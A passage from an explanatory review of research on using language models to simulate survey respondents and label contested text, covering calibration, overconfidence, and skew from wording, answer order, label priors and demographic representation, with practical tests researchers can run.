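Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5 each. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it could reason before answering. The score doesn't show whether a model's predictions are too even or too extreme. If people split 80/20, a model scores 40 whether it predicts 62/38 or 98/2. A score of 40.80 therefore doesn't support Hu and colleagues' interpretation that the best model's predictions are closer to an even spread than to the human answers.

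Models did best on ordinary opinion questions. On humor ratings and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than a guess that spreads probability equally across the answers. Hu and colleagues also compared 13 *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions scored up to 40 points higher where people agreed but lower where people were most divided. However, the researchers read token probabilities from the base models and asked the trained ones for verbalized distributions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the method used to get the probabilities.

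In November 2026, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) still cited 40.80 as the best score for current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so this result is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested somewhat newer models on a survey of US attitudes and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. They gave each model a respondent's demographic profile and asked for either one answer or a probability for each possible answer. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the pooled results and the human answers.

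| Model | US attitudes, one answer | US attitudes, probabilities | World values, one answer | World values, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Asking for probabilities worked far better in every case. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the best US results as essentially the human distribution, but small JSD values can be misleading. If people split 50/50 and a model predicts 62/38, the JSD is also about 0.011.

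The models did worse at predicting individuals. On the US questions, the best LLM chose a person's actual answer 58.9% of the time, matching a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with similar demographics. A simple statistical model trained on the survey reached 62.2%. On the world values questions, the best LLM was right 27.7% of the time and the lookup table 38.8%.

The models also made groups look too different. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Too little variation within each group would raise this percentage, but the differences between groups were also two to four times too large. A Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that synthetic surveys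 estimated public opinion poorly. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with reasoning off or set to low. The researchers work at the company Artificial Societies. They deliberately gave no overall score, and the strongest model varied by test. Qwen3.8-27B came closest to people's answers on one personality questionnaire, but its distance from them was still large, at 0.38. On another questionnaire, it endorsed opposite statements 24% of the time, compared with 8% for people.

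A separate test measured how much people's ratings of a policy argument changed depending on who made it. Grok 4.3 had the smallest average error, at 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and Claude Opus 5 had the largest, at 1.10. The average effect among people was only 0.52 points. The models' ratings again varied less than people's. On a question about immigration, people used all eleven points of the scale, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10.

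Training on human data can reduce the problem. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, fine-tuned a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments, partly to restore the missing variation. On held-out experiments, its average error in Cohen's d was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for general-purpose LLMs. Chiron's error is much lower, but it is still as large as many effects that researchers want to detect, since psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

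### Good enough for pilots and rankings?

Defenders of simulated respondents can accept most of this and still argue that many uses don't require the full distribution. For example, a researcher who wants to know which of ten messages works best only needs to rank them.

The strongest evidence for this reply comes from a study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 US survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the results.

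GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. This error doesn't show up in a correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. It doesn't affect rankings either, but a researcher who used the predicted effects to choose a pilot's sample size would recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

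The evidence is weaker outside survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations for 606 effects from *megastudies*, which test many interventions at once, though expert forecasters did no better. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) also reports low correlations for field experiments and for differences in effects between demographic groups, although it defends the approach. Popular AI's *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (2026) describes a promising study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs in which simulated consumers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys, but the study tested ratings of product ideas, not purchases.

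Elections test synthetic survey data against real behavior. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, across 14 US Senate races, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Even by its figures, the synthetic data was not wildly wrong, but a campaign that already had polling averages would have gained no accuracy by replacing them.

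The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for screening. A researcher with ten messages and enough money to test three can reasonably use an LLM to help choose the three, then measure their effects on people. Using it to decide which message to show each demographic group would be much riskier, since differences between groups are among the things LLMs predict worst.

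## Testing whether LLM confidence is too high

Simulated survey respondents give answers that vary too little. Similarly, LLM probabilities for single items are often too close to 0% or 100%. *Overconfidence* is a model's average confidence minus the share of its answers that are right. If an LLM labels 200 comments with an average confidence of 95%, and 170 of the labels (85%) match the majority vote, it is overconfident by 10 points.

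The gap is usually larger when measured against individual votes. One randomly chosen vote per comment is enough to measure it if the calculation compares only averages, because noise in the votes then cancels out.

### Four quick tests

A cluster of scores near 100% is the easiest sign of overconfidence to spot. A tester can count the scores of 95% or more and check how many of those answers are right. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100% on 68.4% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95%, and 85% of those answers were right. Small models can be more extreme. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that six of seven models stated 95% or more on over 87% of trials. High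 scores can still be justified, since an LLM that gets 97% of easy items right should state about 97% on them.

The next step is to count how many different scores the LLM uses, and what share of items get the three most frequent ones. Dai and Wang's models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the three most frequent covered 78% to 92% of responses. The entropy of the scores was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, compared with 6.66 bits if a model used every number equally often. An LLM that nearly always states 90, 95 or 100 can't distinguish a comment that splits people 60/40 from one that splits them 80/20.

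Using a confidence scale from 0 to 20 helped a little. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, relative to what the model's accuracy would allow, with 1 as the ideal. Switching to the 0 to 20 scale raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse.

Researchers can test whether an LLM is too certain on items that divide people by comparing the average entropy of its distributions with that of the human votes, using items where at least a third of the annotators dissented. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while a 95/5 answer from an LLM has 0.29. Researchers should choose the items with half of the votes and compute the human entropy from the other half, because some items look contested only by chance. Entropy computed from a few votes is too low on average, so the comparison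 tends to understate the LLM's excess certainty. This test measures how uncertain the LLM is on average across contested items, whereas the weak entropy correlations on emotion labels concerned *which* items the LLMs were uncertain about.

A final test is to ask the LLM about each category in a separate conversation and add up its confidence scores. A total well above 100% suggests overconfidence, unless the comment supports two readings. Asking what share of annotators would choose each label rules out that explanation, because the shares must add up to 100%.

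### More confidence in the model's own answers

When a model rates each answer option separately, its confidence scores often add up to more than 100%, and the total rises when the conversation presents an answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on exam questions with four options. They showed each model a question with one option given as the answer, asked how confident it was that the answer was correct, and repeated this for the other three options. The answer appeared either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

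| Measure | Extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's own | Increase in expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

Only one of the four options is correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%, an average of 25% per option. Depending on the measure, the total was between roughly 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The highest total, 315%, is an average of 79% per option.

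GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without answer options. If deference to the user were the main cause, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that when a model has already given an answer, it treats that as evidence that it was sure of the answer.

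However, the models had not chosen most of these answers. The researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, so the experiment measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model. The prompts for percentages also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the gap.

The remedy is still easy enough to try. After the LLM has labeled a comment, a project can ask for the confidence in a new conversation, with the comment and the label in the user's message. This removes only part of the problem, as the totals of 135% to 243% show. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers, so a project on hate speech would have to check whether the remedy helps at all.

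### An audit of small models

The largest gaps come from *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), an audit that ran every question with five variants of the prompt. The audit covers 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but its main confidence results come from the five models below. The questions are from MMLU-Pro and have ten answer options.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbalized confidence |
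|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |

On MMLU-Pro, verbalized confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same items. But the models knew little of the material, judging by their accuracy against the 10% expected from guessing. On easier tasks that are much closer to ordinary annotation, including movie review sentiment, news topics and natural language inference, neither kind of confidence was consistently better calibrated.

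The audit also found problems in how researchers process the responses. With one wording of the prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral's responses to movie reviews contained a readable confidence score. Researchers who drop unreadable responses should report how many they dropped for each prompt. Dividing token probabilities by their total over the valid labels changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, so two studies of the same model can report different ECEs just because only one of them did this.

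Scoring errors can also make a model look overconfident. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering but scored only the first character of the response, average measured accuracy on science questions fell from 80% to 14%. The responses began with words such as "Let", so the first character was not the answer, and most of the final answers were right. Reading twenty of an LLM's confident errors is therefore worthwhile before attributing them to the model.

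### Larger and newer models

The strongest models do not show gaps of 60 points, but some are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged about 92%, and 89% of its answers were right.

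When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80%. The automatic grader had again marked some correct answers as wrong, and provisional corrections lowered the 72% to about 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in a study that asked models to tell photographic portraits from AI-generated ones. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. For five models released in July, the gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from −5.7 to +3.3 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was +0.1. Its confidence was high in both studies, but its accuracy was also high on the portraits. However, it was only 8.5 points more confident on average when it was right than when it was wrong,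 so its individual scores were not very informative despite the tiny average gap.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that their confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Overconfidence measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to overconfidence on another, and subtracting a fixed number of points from a model's confidence could worsen underconfidence on easy tests.

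Results also vary by model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 private questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones.

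### Where the excess confidence comes from

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with the same models after *post-training*, which teaches them to follow instructions and produce responses people prefer. The average ECE of the token probabilities rose from 0.062 in the base models to 0.193 in the post-trained models, and to 0.220 when the prompt also used the chat format.

One cause of overconfidence is the *reward model*, which scores responses during training so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. An LLM trained on such scores learns to state high confidence. The researchers tried two fixes. The first trains the reward model on examples with explicit confidence scores, so that its scores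 better reflect whether the stated confidence matches the response's quality. The second adjusts each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both lowered the calibration error and kept performance about the same.

Preference training can't be the only cause, because the probabilities base models give are poorly calibrated too. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted base models for percentages, the expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options was between 0.17 and 0.52.

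Two interpretability studies looked inside the models for the cause of overconfidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the transcript with correct ones and traced which components shifted the models toward or away from high ratings. They found a small set, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raised confidence largely regardless of whether the answer was right. Mostly the same components appeared across three sets of questions.

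Weakening the signal from ten of these components cut Qwen's ECE on trivia questions from 0.492 to 0.111. Overwriting their output cut Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018, but the same intervention lowered its ECE on exam questions by only 3%. On trivia, it also had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a milder intervention that left ECE at 0.063 (0.146), so it probably removed useful information along with the excess confidence. Both models had been through post-training, so the study can't show whether post-training created these components. It also doesn't explain the rest of the process that produces a confidence score.

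Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one, so the clues don't settle whether it is in the blue one. In such cases, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it completed a sentence and could use "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its certainty from 1 to 5.

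The researchers identified 20 internal features that push the model toward words like "might". Amplifying them corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 errors where the model should have answered "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 errors in the ratings. The model gave the top rating an average probability of 95% in those cases, and the researchers do not explain why. They tested one small model with reasoning turned off. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a numerical score reflects the same uncertainty as the model's wording.

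A model may contain information about whether its answers are right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, measured how well different signals in Gemma 3 4B separated right from wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence, which was at its maximum for 97.7% of answers, scored 0.554. The entropy of the model's token probabilities scored 0.701, and a simple classifier trained on its internal activity scored 0.837. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how often it had been right in ten attempts at each question. This raised the score for stated confidence to 0.774, but accuracy fell by 7.5 points and nearly every stated confidence became either 5% or 95%. These values were still too extreme, since only 77% of the answers given 95% confidence were right.

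### Confidence that tracks accuracy but not people

Some models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of four models, including GPT-4o, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again and allowed the models to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening the internal confidence signal reduced abstentions, and weakening it increased them. Verbalized confidence also helped predict abstention, though it separated right from wrong answers less well than corrected token probabilities did.

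Reasoning models can come close to known probabilities. In LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. Five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence when the actual probability averaged 54.2%, while six chat models averaged 66.5% when it averaged 52.8%. The two groups differ in more than reasoning, but *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt contained three examples of slow reasoning.

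The result was the opposite when the target was human judgment. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, the model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6 points without reasoning and by 21.3 points with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. The test covered only one model and one kind of task, but it shows that more reasoning does not guarantee a better estimate of what people think.

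Uncertainty about an answer and disagreement among people have different sources. Nobody can know whether a 40-year-old will die within five years of turning 80, but everyone who consults the life table will state the same probability. The annotators of the disputed comment may each be sure of their answer and still split 60/40.

Suppose an LLM picks the majority label 90% of the time, both on clear comments, where 95% of people choose that label, and on contested ones, where 60% do. If it states 90% confidence on every comment, it is perfectly calibrated against the majority label. But on average, 86% of people agree with its label on the clear comments and 58% on the contested ones, so as a forecast of votes, its confidence is 4 points too high on the clear comments and 32 points too high on the contested ones. If reasoning raised both its accuracy and its confidence to 100%, the gap on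 contested comments would grow to 40 points.

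## Testing for skew by wording, answer order and point of view

If 60% of people find a comment hateful, an overconfident LLM might estimate 95%, while a *skewed* LLM might estimate 40%. The skewed estimate gets the majority view wrong, and adjusting the temperature can't fix that. To detect skew, a researcher can change something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and measure how much the probability changes.

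### Answer letters and positions

When a prompt asks whether a comment is "A. hateful" or "B. not hateful", a model may be biased toward the letter A or the first answer, regardless of the comment. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models questions from a US census survey and found a general bias toward answers labeled "A".

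Separating the effect of an answer's label from the effect of its position requires changing one without the other. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models picking from long lists favored early entries even when the numbering was reversed, so position mattered more than the numbers. The preferred position varies, though. According to *QSTN* (2025), an earlier study of survey questions found that all nine of its models favored an answer more when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer over 20 times more often in last place than in first.

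*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions with the correct answer placed in each of the four positions. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, with reasoning modes turned off.

| Model | English, immediate answer | English, immediate answer, five examples | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
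|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models were generally steadier, but GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese shows that a test in one language is weak evidence of how a model behaves in another. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune to such skew.

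These figures probably understate the problem for contested comments, because a model that knows the right answer will pick it in any position. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that the format of a question moved answers most on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided. Huang models the log-odds of an answer as

log(p/(1 − p)) = (θ ± m)/s,

where θ is the model's leaning on the item, m is the pull of the format, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the leaning does. A pull that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 99% only to 99.9%.

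To test for skew from answer order, a researcher can ask about each item twice, once with "hateful" listed first and once with it listed last. The difference between the two probabilities measures the effect of order, and averaging them cancels most of it. With k categories, k calls are enough to put each category in every position once. Repeating calls with the same order cannot reveal the effect.

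If answer order has a strong effect, averaging the probabilities from both orders moves the result toward 50%. Suppose a model would give 70% if order had no effect, but order shifts the log-odds by 2 in either direction. The two probabilities are then 95% and 24%, which average 59%. Averaging the log-odds recovers the 70%, but fails if either probability is exactly 0% or 100%. A project that can afford only one call per item should randomize the order, so that the order effect doesn't favor the same category throughout the dataset.

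### Response biases in people and LLMs

People are sensitive to the form of a question too. They tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and in written surveys they favor answers near the top of a list. If LLMs had the same biases, they might still reproduce the answers people give to a particular questionnaire.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this on nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, using 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to change people's answers, such as reversing the options or removing the middle one. Others differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which people can still understand. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version.

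No model reproduced all five of the human biases tested, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters. Where these errors affected both a base Llama 2 model and its chat version, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version. How well a model matched human opinions did not predict whether it had human-like biases. The study relied on earlier research for the direction of each human bias, so it can't show whether the models' shifts were the right size.

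Newer models also depart from the human pattern. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models the same legal classification questions in several forms. In English, replacing a choice between two named options with a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. The table shows GPT-4o's results, calculated from Braun's counts.

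| Form of the question | Answers that reject the first option |
|---|---|
| Choice between two named options | 37% |
| Yes/no question | 63% |
| "Do you agree …?" | 58% |
| "Do you disagree …?" | 57% |

All five models rejected the first option more often in every one of Braun's yes/no forms than when both options were named. This includes the "disagree" version, where "no" accepts the first option. GPT-4o said "no" there 43% of the time, although it had chosen that option 63% of the time when both were named. These counts don't support Braun's conclusion that models favor the word "no" whatever it means. The pattern looks more like reluctance to accept what the question proposes than attraction to a word, but a preference for the first option when both were named could also produce it.

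Huang's experiment can separate such explanations. It tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas, varying whether the question asked about approval or opposition, which answer came first, and whether the answers were yes/no or neutral labels. Every model showed at least one measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was on average 70 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no", although some of its answers were unusable.

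GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference for either word, so a test that only reversed the question would have passed it. But with neutral labels, it was 42 points more likely to choose a course when that meant giving an affirmative verdict. More reasoning cut the gap to 22 points. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position but not the preference for a word. So although reasoning models show almost no skew on exam questions, they still show it on moral judgments, and there is little reason to expect them to be nearly free of it on hate speech.

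### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Negation causes some of the largest shifts. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether one statement followed from another. The models' average accuracy varied by only about four points across five positive forms, such as "Is it true that …?" and "Is it correct that …?". But Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78% of questions correctly when they used "incorrect" or "invalid", and only 21% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Part of this drop reflects an ambiguous question, because "Is it not correct that …?" often invites a "yes" in ordinary English. Annotation prompts should still avoid the construction.

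To test their own prompt, researchers can write about five paraphrases that leave the codebook's definition unchanged and run each one several times on the same items. For one item, the variance due to wording is approximately

variance of the paraphrase averages − (variance between repeated calls / calls per paraphrase).

The second term removes the variation that would appear even if wording had no effect. The researcher should also compare each paraphrase's average over the whole dataset. Suppose the paraphrases give average probabilities of hate speech between 22% and 31%. The choice of wording changes the estimated rate of hate speech by up to nine percentage points, and labeling more comments won't narrow that range. Averaging over the paraphrases reduces the effect of wording but doesn't remove any error they all share.

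### A preference that exists before the model reads the text

A model may also favor a category regardless of the text it is labeling, perhaps because the category's name is a common word or because most examples in the prompt carry that label. This could contribute to the excess of "disapproval" in the emotion study. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) found substantial label bias across ten LLMs and 279 classification tasks. The bias persisted in larger models, with examples in the prompt, and after existing corrections, though the paper's new method reduced it considerably.

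The test is to replace the comment with an empty string or "N/A" and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If eₖ is the probability of category k without the text and qₖ is the probability with it, a simple correction is

corrected qₖ ∝ qₖ / eₖ.

If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 70% with the comment left blank and 80% with the comment included, the corrected probability is 63%, because most of the model's lean toward "hateful" was present before it read the comment. Hasan and colleagues trace this correction to 2021. Later versions replace the empty text with random words from the same domain, or use the average prediction over a batch of items.

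The correction assumes that every category is equally likely before the model sees a comment. If 10% of a forum's comments are hateful, 10% is a sensible answer for an unseen comment, and dividing by it would make hate speech look far too common. The model may also classify a blank comment as harmless rather than treat it as missing information. The blank-prompt result is therefore better evidence that a preference exists than a basis for correcting it, unless the researcher knows the real category shares. The blank prompt also needs to be run with both answer orders, because when "hateful" is listed first, a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for "hateful".

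### Examples labeled by majority vote

Labeled examples in the prompt should weaken a model's initial preferences, but majority labels may do this poorly. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, on emotions and moral values in Reddit comments. They measured a model's *prior* by giving it example texts with randomly assigned labels, and its *posterior* by giving it the same texts with their real labels. "Posterior" here means the model's predictions after seeing the evidence, not η(x).

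With majority labels, the posterior tended to fall back to the prior, as if the model had ignored the labels. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest that this happens because different annotators are in the majority on different items, so the labels follow no consistent rule. The models usually predicted one person's labels better than majority labels. One annotator chose "authority" whenever a comment mentioned an authority figure, and using that person's examples improved predictions of the label in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

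The models also tended to resemble annotators who often disagreed with the majority. In 17 of 24 comparisons with 45 examples in the prompt, the closer an annotator was to the majority, the worse the model predicted that person's answers or the less it gained from their examples. Only six of these negative trends were statistically significant, as was one positive trend. The study covers just 11 annotators, with 71 to 100 test items per group, and the pattern did not clearly reappear when the models reasoned step by step. The results are a good reason to check which annotators an LLM resembles, but they are too weak to show that LLMs generally resemble those in the minority.

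Two checks take little work if the dataset keeps individual votes. A researcher can shuffle the labels in the examples to see whether the predictions change, and can calculate the LLM's agreement with each annotator separately. If shuffling barely changes the predictions, the LLM is not learning from the examples how these annotators label.

### Whose opinions the model gives

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the prompt told a model to answer as a member of the group. The models' answers matched those of people over 65 and widowed people particularly poorly.

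*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset contains 353 questions from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Naming a country could produce stereotyped justifications, and translating the questions did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak the language.

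Skew from answer order complicates comparisons between models and groups of people. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomized the order, the models chose each answer nearly equally often. Such a model appears to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models to write out answer distributions for 144 questions, rather than using token probabilities. They compared these distributions with those of 66 countries and regions. Their score was based on the Wasserstein distance, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States but 0.786 for Egypt, and seemed to express an average view across countries.

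These scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing 25% for every answer on a four-point scale scores 0.83 when people's answers split 40/30/20/10. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also found that prompting in a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. This differs from the earlier result for translation, so prompting in the country's language is worth trying.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a prompt mentions a country affects the model's answers. In three versions of the prompt, they told the model that the user came from the country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows the average distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

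| Model | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Asking the model to predict what others would say worked best for three of the four models. The models gave only one answer per question, which can't match the spread of answers in a divided population, so even a perfect forecaster's distance from that population would be well above zero. The ranking still supports asking for a prediction instead of asking the model to play a role. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions were difficult with every prompt.

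### A correct average with two wrong groups

An LLM can match the overall vote share while misrepresenting the groups that cast the votes. Suppose a forum has two groups of users, and the researcher asks the LLM about each group separately.

| Group | Share of users | People who find the comment hateful | LLM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| All users | 100% | 58% | 58% |

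The LLM's total is exactly right, but its estimate is 10 points too high for group A and 40 points too low for group B. It also gets the direction of the difference between the groups wrong. If the comment targets group B, a moderation system built on these estimates would fail to account for the people whose views matter most.

Like the check for overconfidence, this one needs only one vote per comment, but from each group. With 200 comments, noise in the votes adds a standard error of at most about 3.5 points to each group's average signed error (the LLM's estimate minus the vote). Opposite errors on different topics can average to zero, so the researcher should also check each topic separately.

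A model can match the share of each group that gives each answer and still simulate unrealistic respondents. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model represent demographic groups. Training the model on text written by a group's members matched answers to individual questions better, while having it role-play was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither method reproduced the human pattern of correlations. A simulation could therefore match how many people distrust banks and how many distrust courts, but be wrong about whether they are the same people.

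### When skew is worse than noise

Random errors largely cancel out when a researcher averages over many items. If one LLM's estimates miss by 20 points in random directions, its average over 400 comments misses by only about one point. If another LLM's estimates are all 5 points too high, its average is also 5 points too high, however many comments are included. The second LLM is worse for estimating how common hate speech is, even though its individual estimates are far closer.

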